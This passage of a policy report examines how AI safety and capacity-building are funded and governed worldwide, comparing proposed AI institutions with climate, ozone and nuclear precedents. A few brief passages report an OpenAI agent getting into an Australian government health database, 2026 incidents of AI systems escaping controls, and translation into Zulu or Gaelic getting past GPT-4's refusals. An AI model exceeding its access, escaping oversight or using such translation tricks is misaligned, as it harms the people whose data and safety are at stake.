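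At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, the top of his range. He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026), which is true of a company with sales above $300 billion.

The fund has received no pledges because it does not exist yet. In July 2026 Guterres was still promising to present recommendations for it soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). It remained a proposal in November, and his successor will inherit it.

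The UN already runs a small fund of this type, the Digital Cooperation Fund, which it opened in 2023 to pay for work on AI governance, digital public services and open-source software. According to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), donors including Germany, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the Gates Foundation had committed a total of $8.6 million by March 2026. The new target is about 350 times that amount.

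### Ways of raising the money

Guterres expects most of the money to come from voluntary contributions by governments and foundations. Because many governments are short of funds, he added several less common sources.

One is a donation from large technology platforms of 0.01–0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions", a phrase he did not define. If it meant all sales, a company with $400 billion a year would give between $40 million and $200 million. Ten such companies would fill the fund in seven and a half years at the lower rate, or a year and a half at the higher one. His model is the charge on airline tickets that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. The charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. But governments such as France made it compulsory for passengers, whereas the technology companies could stop giving at any time.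 He also suggested a similar donation from cryptocurrency exchanges, whose revenue rises and falls with the market.

Another option is to borrow against future aid, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges for 10–20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi can spend the proceeds immediately. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. If donors promised $100 million a year for ten years and investors wanted 4% interest, the bonds would raise about $811 million at once, and the other $189 million would go to investors as interest. Borrowing suits vaccines, which protect a child for decades, and it might suit training. It suits computers less well, because they would be out of date long before the donors had finished paying.

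Creditors could also cancel a country's debt if the country spent the same amount on AI. A government that owed $50 million would still have to find the money, but it would spend it at home. If the country was never likely to repay, the creditor gives up little, while the country takes on a real expense for something it may need less than clinics. Guterres acknowledged that such swaps need safeguards.

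His remaining options include adding development bank loans to the fund's grants and using public money to reduce the risk for private investors in local AI companies. The second option works only where a company can expect to make a profit, so it would do little for the lowest tier.

Companies could also give help in kind, such as computing credits or training, at or below cost. Guterres says they would get access to new markets and talent in return. That may be a fair exchange, but a ministry that builds its systems on one company's free credits may find it expensive to switch providers.

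The bonds have the best record of these options, but they depend on a binding promise, which is what governments have so far been least willing to give. The United States is an unlikely donor. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) records that in September 2026 Michael Kratsios repeated his New Delhi objection to global governance to the UN Security Council.

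### China's offer

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). President Xi Jinping presented it as China's answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres attended and called the organization a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023.

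Ten of the World AI Cooperation Organization's 29 founders are African and twelve are Asian, according to MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they include Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Eight more countries, among them Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Sudan, signed at the end of July, Chinese state television reported. In November China became the first of what were by then 38 founding members to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and the organisation was not yet fully operational.

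Its first priority is capacity-building, through training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. Its second is to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, and to encourage open-source development. Its third is to support the UN's role in governing AI. Xinhua reported these plans in July without mentioning a budget, a scale of contributions or a fund, so members may get training and introductions to suppliers but cannot yet count on funding.

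The agreement aims for AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but none of its three priorities involves testing models or preventing loss of control. According to Xinhua, membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development, and a government could easily use that wording to object to mandatory tests before release. The lack of any priority on loss of control is striking because a Chinese standards committee made preventing it one of its principles in 2025. China appears to address that danger through domestic rules and talks with the United States, while offering development to other countries.

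WAICO's supporters can reply that poorer countries asked for capacity and that China is offering it without political conditions. Matching supply with demand also helps Chinese companies find customers, much as American export finance helps American chip makers. A poorer country can gain from both offers, and members stay free to cooperate with others. Kazakhstan, for example, signed both the WAICO agreement and the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing of frontier models.

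### The main flows of money

Some public money already reaches people working on AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025 and access to public supercomputers. In 2024 the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute, and Canada's federal budget included C$50 million over five years for a Canadian one.

A few wealthy donors pay for much of the independent research on catastrophic risk. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it offered about $40 million in a single round for technical research on making AI systems safe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies mainly on the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, granted about $34 million in 2025, most of it for work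 on AI.

Other foundations concentrate on how AI affects people now. In October 2025 ten American foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, which is to spend $500 million over five years on subjects such as jobs, education, democracy and culture. Current AI, the public-interest partnership launched at the Paris summit, started with promises of $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies including Google. It hopes to reach $2.5 billion over five years.

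The largest promise is a $60 billion AI fund for Africa, which African leaders resolved to set up at a summit in Kigali in April 2025 with public, private and philanthropic money. In his report three months later, Guterres warned that several recent announcements, which he did not name, had no clear source of funding. No published accounts show how much of the $60 billion has arrived. In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised a further $1 billion for AI projects in Africa.

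Britain, Canada and the Gates Foundation announced an £80 million programme at Bletchley Park in 2023. It is about one six-hundredth the size of the African fund, but it is part of Artificial Intelligence for Development, an effort that Guterres could cite as already paying for projects.

| Money | Year | Amount | Who pays | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025 | about £66 million a year | British government | Annual budget |
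| US AI Safety Institute | 2024 | up to $10 million | US Congress | Annual budget |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Canadian government | Budget commitment |
| Coefficient Giving, one round for technical safety | 2025 | about $40 million | Moskovitz and Tuna | Offer to applicants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | about $34 million, mostly for AI | Mainly Tallinn | Grants |
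| Humanity AI | 2025 | $500 million over five years | Ten US foundations | Promise |
| Current AI | 2025 | $400 million | France, foundations, companies | Promise |
| AI for Development | 2023 | £80 million | Britain, Canada, Gates Foundation | Projects under way |
| African AI fund | 2025 | $60 billion | No named donors | Resolution |
| UN Digital Cooperation Fund | 2023–2026 | $8.6 million | Governments and foundations | Commitments |
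| UN Global Fund for AI | 2026 | $3 billion | Nobody yet | Proposal |

A ratio calculated from this table would be misleading. Humanity AI's $500 million comes to $100 million a year, more than the $74 million from the two donors to catastrophic-risk research, but the $100 million is an average over five years, most of which are still to come. The $74 million combines one round of offers with one year of grants, and it excludes Coefficient Giving's other grants for AI safety.

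The purposes also overlap. Britain's institute studies bioweapons and loss of control, but it works with the Home Office on AI-made images of child abuse, which are a present harm. Humanity AI includes security among its subjects. The $60 billion for Africa would include money from private investors who expect a return, so it is more like the French investment announcements of 2025 than a grant. The table omits AI companies' spending on the safety of their own models because they do not publish comparable figures. That spending may well exceed every grant in the table.

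The figures are evidence against the strongest version of the crowding-out claim. The foundations behind Humanity AI made their pledge more than two years after the public warnings about extinction, so those warnings did not end funding for work on present harms. Funding totals cannot show whether the foundations would have given more, or sooner, if nobody had talked about extinction.

Geography matters more to who gets AI funding than the choice between present harms and long-term risk. The institutes, most of the donors and most of the people they pay are in rich countries, while the money meant for poorer countries is mostly promised rather than paid. Guterres calculated that even if the African fund covered every country on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing from the recent announcements. These gaps resemble the one between climate pledges and payments,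 but AI funding has no official count like the one kept for climate finance.

### Work that serves both purposes

Testing models in languages that AI serves poorly is the clearest example of spending that reduces both present harms and catastrophic risk. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered them 79% of the time but refused nearly all of them in English. This weakness endangers a Zulu speaker who asks a chatbot about medicines, and it lets a would-be bomb maker anywhere get around the safeguards with a free translation tool.

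The network of safety institutes has paid for some of this work through the Singapore-led exercise that included Kiswahili. The amounts are small, and the network tests a language only if a member chooses it. Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak, was not among the exercise's ten languages. The AI companies that promised in New Delhi to improve their testing in such languages will pay for it and choose the languages themselves.

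At the close of the Bridgetown summit, Guterres argued that openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The incident was a breach of Australia's systems, and it also gave researchers evidence about how agents behave when nobody is watching them closely. A single reporting office could serve both the government and researchers, and also handle complaints about a biased welfare algorithm.

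It would also be cheap. If each of the world's 25 or so low-income countries employed five analysts to receive and act on alerts, at $60,000 a year each including equipment, the total would be $7.5 million a year, a quarter of 1% of the proposed UN fund. Nobody has offered to pay it. The signers of the Paris Call promised to warn one another, and the United States and China have a narrow agreement on AI incidents, but neither arrangement includes money for countries that lack the staff to use a warning.

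The UN fund could cover both kinds of work if its managers chose to. Guterres included training for regulators and legislators in the minimum that every country needs, and this would help with both. But he justified the fund as a way to support development, and none of his options reserves a share for safety. A country in the lowest tier would probably, and understandably, spend its grant on computers and training first.

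### Who controls the spending

Guterres proposed that a steering committee run the fund, with seats for donors, UN agencies and others, including representatives of the countries that benefit. He did not say how many seats each would have. The number matters because two recipients on a committee of twenty could not block a decision, whereas developing countries hold half the seats on the ozone fund's committee. Guterres also proposed that independent experts assess projects and that payments depend on results.

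The second condition can reduce the control that the first seems to give. If a country receives its next payment only after it has trained 200 programmers, its ministry will train programmers, even if it has since learned that it needs auditors. Guterres took the idea from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which reduces the problem by having people in each country design the programmes. That fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, so the method can work on a large scale. But its targets, such as the number of patients in treatment, are easier to agree on than a measure of AI capacity.

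The existing Digital Cooperation Fund gives outsiders much less. UN agencies run its projects. Universities and non-profits may join these projects using only their own resources, but they take no part in decisions about the fund or its projects.

According to Xinhua, WAICO's members are to deal with one another as sovereign equals. The agreement contains rules for making decisions, but there is no money to apply them to until the members decide who contributes what. China will host the headquarters and is the member best able to pay, so it may have more influence than formally equal votes would suggest.

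Private foundations answer to their own boards. Coefficient Giving can fund a neglected line of research within months, without persuading a parliament or waiting for consensus, and much of the early work on catastrophic risk depended on that freedom. The foundations behind Humanity AI have the same freedom to fund work on present harms. But a Kenyan clinic that wants its chatbot checked has no vote in either group, and its best chance to influence how money is spent may be through its own government's budget.

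## How far the climate record applies to AI

The five climate and ozone cases and the three AI cases compare as follows.

| Case | The divide | The alliance | Who paid | What was delivered | Did the divide narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone fund, from 1990 | Limits on CFCs for all, or cheap refrigerators for the poor | India and China held out together, then joined | Rich countries, roughly by UN dues | $6.2 billion in budgets; 99.5% of the listed substances gone | Yes, though the two sides still argue over each budget |
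| Kyoto, from 1997 | Whether developing countries must limit emissions | G77 and China kept their exemption; the US Senate opposed it | Rich countries, through their own cuts and a levy on credits | Emissions about 7% lower in ratifying industrialised countries; just over $200 million for adaptation | No |
| Paris 2015 and Antalya 2026 | Limits for all, or money and recognition of losses | High Ambition Coalition of rich and vulnerable states | No fixed payer | The 1.5°C aim and an article on loss and damage; no overall pact in 2026 | In 2015, but not in 2026 |
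| The $100 billion promise, from 2009 | Mitigation or adaptation | Africa, small islands and the poorest countries pressed for adaptation | Rich countries, development banks, private investors | $136.7 billion counted in 2024, a quarter for adaptation | Only inside the Green Climate Fund |
| Loss and damage fund, from 1991 | Whether rich countries pay for harm | A united G77 and China | Voluntary donors, $822 million pledged | Nothing paid out by late October 2026 | On the principle, hardly on the money |
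| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Catastrophic risk or access and investment | 28 countries at Bletchley, nine on the Paris Call | Each government, for its own institute | Voluntary declarations, a scientific report, a network of institutes | No, the agenda changed instead |
| UN meetings on AI, 2026 | Control of frontier models or capacity | Nordic states with some developing ones | Nobody yet | A panel, a yearly dialogue and several appeals | In words |
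| Money for AI safety and capacity | Research in rich countries or capacity in poor ones | None across the blocs | Rich governments, foundations, companies | Safety grants paid; most capacity money only promised | No |

The cases in the table are not all independent tests, because the four rows after the ozone fund involve the same convention and much the same dispute. The ozone case is the only one in which rich countries paid regularly and developing countries accepted binding limits. Whether governments could repeat that for AI depends on how AI differs from ozone depletion.

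### Who causes the danger

Almost everyone emits greenhouse gases, whereas a few companies in the United States and China build most frontier AI. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate practitioner, suggests that this might make AI the more tractable problem. Chips come from even fewer places. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the United States and its democratic allies accounted for more than 90% of the value of the supply chain, and a single Taiwanese company made 90% of advanced AI chips. Governments could start with a small number of factories and data centres, as the ozone treaty started with the plants that made CFCs.

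Advanced AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, which makes an agreement between them easier but a bargain between rich and poor countries harder. Kenya and Barbados lack the leverage that India and China had over the ozone treaty, so neither the United States nor China has to pay them to sign.

Governments also have less control over AI than they had over CFCs. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) points out that a few private companies make many of the important decisions, including what to build, how fast, and when to release it. States can still close a market or cut off electricity and chips, but they may not want to do this to their own leading firms.

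### Years instead of decades

Tech Policy Press' *After Paris What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change* warns the organisers of AI summits that it took 21 years of COPs to reach the Paris Agreement. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, the complexity of those tasks would grow between four and thirteen times in the fifteen months it took to negotiate the climate convention, and delegates to similar talks on AI would be signing rules for systems they had not seen when they started.

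One advantage of the short timescale is that voters who pay for AI safety now may benefit from it themselves, so the dispute over discounting future benefits matters less than it does for climate.

Climate talks give governments many chances to correct one another, but AI may not. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post about artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most mental work as well as people), makes this argument with a game. Two powers each choose whether to hold back or race, and each ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

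The post argues that each country at first gains more from free riding on others' emissions cuts than from a stable climate, but that the damage accumulates until the reverse is true. Cutting emissions is then the best choice for any country that trusts the others to do the same. With AGI, the reward for racing while others hold back doesn't shrink, and the winner may never have to compete again.

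The post also contains the best reply to its own argument. Winning is worth something only if the winner can control what it has built. Suppose a government values winning at 100, a shared and safe outcome at 60, and losing control at 0. If it expects the other side to hold back, racing makes sense only if it thinks its chance of keeping control is above 60%. Evidence that AI systems escape their controls, such as the incidents of 2026, can therefore make holding back the better choice. But the incidents would have to convince both governments, and each would have to know that the other was convinced.

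A serious AI incident may not be enough to bring about an adequate international response. Chesterman notes that the major international institutions came out of crises, the UN out of the Second World War and the nuclear inspectorate out of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Notes from the other existential risk* is more sceptical that crises are enough, because repeated weather disasters have not produced a proportionate response. Pakistan's 2022 floods fit both views, since they helped developing countries win a loss and damage fund, but the fund was still nearly empty.

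### Counting tons and testing models

A ton of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, but AI danger has no comparable unit. Ministers have still not agreed on the thresholds they promised in Seoul.

Computing power is usually proposed as the quantity to regulate. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a market in permits for the largest training runs, modelled on the EU's carbon market. A regulator would cap the total computing power for such runs, and developers would buy and trade permits. A developer whose model did well in independent safety tests would need fewer permits for the same run. Cloud companies already meter and bill computing power by the hour, so inspectors could check it.

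Christoph concedes that computing power is not harm, and that developers might split one large run into several small ones to stay under the limit. The connection between computing power and ability also keeps changing. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a fixed cap would, after three years, allow models that would once have needed eight times the permitted computing power, whereas the danger from a ton of carbon would not change nearly that much in the same period.

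The alternative is to measure danger directly, which Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects to be more accurate but harder to verify. He examined the conditions for ending eight sets of agreements, including the nuclear treaties, the ozone treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none defines when it has achieved its purpose and should lapse. The Paris Agreement does not need such a rule, because nobody expects to want high emissions back. Governments that limited AI would want to lift the limit once the technology was safe, and they would have to agree in advance on how to tell. The difficulty of measuring danger therefore makes an AI agreement harder both to sign and to end. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for lifting the limit.

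### Tracing the harm

A victim of an AI incident who can identify the developer has a much simpler claim than Nepal has over its flood. This makes it easier for victims to bargain for compensation, but it also gives companies more reason to resist, because they can foresee having to pay.

The advantage depends on someone keeping records. Chesterman would require enough transparency to connect every AI system to a responsible person, company or state. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains that the UN panel has moved in the opposite direction by adopting a definition of AI that leaves out the people who design and train it. The panel does say in its report that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. But if a later treaty copies the definition, a court would start there when deciding who is liable.

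Many present AI harms are as hard to trace to those responsible as a flood is to particular emitters. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses a job to automation could blame the client, the software firm, the developer of the underlying model, or all the companies whose cheaper services forced the client to automate.

### A technology that everyone wants

*Notes from the other existential risk* says that restraint is harder to argue for with AI than it was with climate, because nobody ever said fossil fuels would cure cancer. This understates the benefits of coal and oil, which brought electricity and transport to billions of people. Similar benefits were at stake in the ozone negotiations, where India nearly stayed out of the treaty because it wanted refrigerators. The difference is that poorer countries hope for frontier AI itself, or at least for what it can do, while in the climate talks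 they could accept solar panels as a substitute for coal.

Rich countries can offer poorer ones AI benefits as well as cash. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, distinguishes between sharing resources such as chips, access to finished models, and profits. Chips are especially scarce in Africa, where AI processors cost 10 to 30 times as much relative to income per person as in rich countries, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) mentions the suggestion that leading states might use sharing AI's benefits to gain a larger part of the world market.

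A bargain is easier to start over AI than over climate, because donors can gain from the AI aid they give, while paying for another country's sea wall earns them nothing. But AI aid can also add to the danger. The ozone fund paid to replace the coolants that damaged the ozone layer, whereas an AI fund that handed out powerful chips or complete models would spread the technology that the rules were meant to control.

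### Duties according to capability

The World Internet Conference report proposes that duties vary with a country's development, technical capacity and institutions, and cites the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities as its precedent. Countries with leading developers would assess and manage the risks of frontier models. Other countries would have fewer duties and a right to oversee the work if the risks affected them. The report argues that developing countries now bear heavy compliance costs under rules they had little part in writing.

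The obvious objection comes from the Kyoto Protocol, whose fixed lists of countries kept China exempt from binding emissions targets as its emissions rose. An AI agreement that exempted some countries would also tempt developers to train dangerous models there.

The best approach is to attach testing duties to models instead of countries. Any company that trains a model above a set level of computing power or tested ability would have to run the same tests wherever it worked. Poor countries would be exempt in practice because nobody trains such models there, and the exemption would end as soon as somebody did. This would fix the Kyoto Protocol's worst flaw, its fixed exemption for developing countries, but would give the United States no new reason to take part.

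Christoph's permits would add funding to the duties, because auction proceeds could pay for auditors and testing centres in poorer countries. Kyoto's levy on carbon credits had the same attraction, but it lost most of its income when their price collapsed. A minimum auction price would guard against that, provided governments set the cap low enough for developers to need the permits.

### An ozone-style fund in return for safety rules

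O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is the fullest version of this idea. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, the countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, and members would jointly deny chips and cloud computing to countries that stayed out. The ozone treaty had counterparts to all three measures.

The ozone fund's formula would give almost nothing to a country without a frontier developer, because complying would cost it hardly anything extra. The payment would have to be a share of the benefits, which is much harder to calculate than the price of a new filling machine. It is also unclear what donors would get in return. O'Keefe thinks sharing would make the rules legitimate and offer an alternative to Chinese aid. Both are real advantages, but a finance minister might value them much less than India's signature on the ozone treaty.

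A donor can reply that countries that are weak today may not stay harmless. Finke reports that one company built a frontier data centre in about four months. If hardware spreads and models get cheaper, a government that has never built a frontier model could host someone who does, and it would be worth paying for that government's membership before that happens.

O'Keefe worries that a country might collect the chips and models and then leave. Access to models that run in the donor's data centres would reduce this risk, because the donor could cut it off. But the recipient would then depend on the donor, and GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists technological self-determination among the main reasons people ask for sharing. O'Keefe also acknowledges that arms control treaties have been persistently underfunded.

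### A compensation fund

The closest working model for compensation comes from nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, one of which examines the industry's liability laws. These laws often make a plant's operator responsible for an accident, cap what it owes, and require insurance or a government guarantee.

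Suppose a similar law limited an AI developer's liability to $1 billion per incident, and an escaped agent did $5 billion of damage. The developer's insurer would pay the first $1 billion, and a fund or a government would have to cover the other $4 billion. If developers had paid into the fund in proportion to the computing power they used, the industry would bear that cost. Otherwise taxpayers would, possibly in a country with no AI industry.

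The strongest objection to a limit on liability is that it weakens the reason to be careful about the largest accidents. Regulators can offset some of this by inspecting developers and charging riskier ones more. A fund also can't compensate anyone for extinction. Grey and Segerie (2025) observe in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that such risks call for prevention because nobody could learn from the mistake afterwards, so a compensation fund would complement safety tests but could never replace them.

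An AI fund would have two advantages over the loss and damage fund. Governments could charge a few identifiable companies instead of relying on voluntary contributions, and most victims of an incident would need to prove only their losses. People who lost jobs to AI or were harmed by biased software would benefit much less, unless the law also covered harms with no single responsible party.

### A scientific panel

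Governments have already copied the UN's climate science panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by creating a UN scientific panel on AI. The IPCC combines many separate models into one assessment. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), it has produced six full reports in 37 years, or about one every six years. The AI panel reports every year, which partly answers the objection that the IPCC is too slow.

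Politics may be a greater weakness. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of an expert workshop, notes that the IPCC works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. Its reports have historically understated the pace of warming relative to the upper range of projections. Participants expected similar pressure on an AI panel, since developers have strong reasons to present their systems' risks as small. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN's AI panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assesses. Such ties could lead a panel to overstate risks as easily as to understate them.

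Cutting the panel off from governments would not solve this. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both scientific independence and political legitimacy, and lose their authority when the two are out of balance.

The AI panel cannot examine a developer's unreleased models without the developer's cooperation, a problem the IPCC never had because anyone can measure carbon dioxide in the air. The panel has warned that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel needs access to the companies more than it needs a better procedure for summarising what they publish.

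### Nuclear, aviation and pandemic models

Many specialists think climate is the wrong precedent for AI. Hatz found that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is often used as a model for AI, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers both a similar agency and a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nuclear comparison is closest for catastrophic risk, where two rival powers each fear that the other will develop the technology first, whereas climate negotiators have never had to inspect a secret weapons programme.

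Critics answer that uranium is physical and scarce while software is easy to copy and hard to detect, and that governments agreed about the bomb after Hiroshima but do not yet agree about AI. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, despite its title, also finds fault with the nuclear model. A country hit by nuclear missiles could fire back, which kept both sides careful, but a country that lost the race to superintelligence might have no way to retaliate.

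In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to preserve the American lead. China could see "Chips for Peace" the same way, although O'Keefe leaves open whether China might join.

Aviation offers a more modest model. NASA runs a system for reporting safety problems, which it set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop wanted a similar neutral centre for AI. Such a centre would suit the mild incidents of 2026 well, in which developers learned things that their competitors and the public also needed to know. It would not pay anyone, and it would do less about a developer that chose to take a risk.

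The World Health Organization's rules require countries to report dangerous outbreaks. The World Internet Conference report proposes similar reporting for AI, along with emergency powers to suspend dangerous experiments or stop the release of a model. Those powers would help in a fast-moving crisis, but the United States, which rejects global governance of AI altogether, is unlikely to let outsiders halt a training run on its territory.

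All of these models raise the question of who pays whom. The nuclear inspectorate also promised to share the peaceful benefits of its technology, and O'Keefe reports that some people in the Global South feel it has fallen short. Nuclear and aviation arrangements are better guides to inspecting laboratories and learning from accidents. The climate talks have a longer record of dividing money between preventing a disaster and repairing present damage, including most of the mistakes made in doing so.
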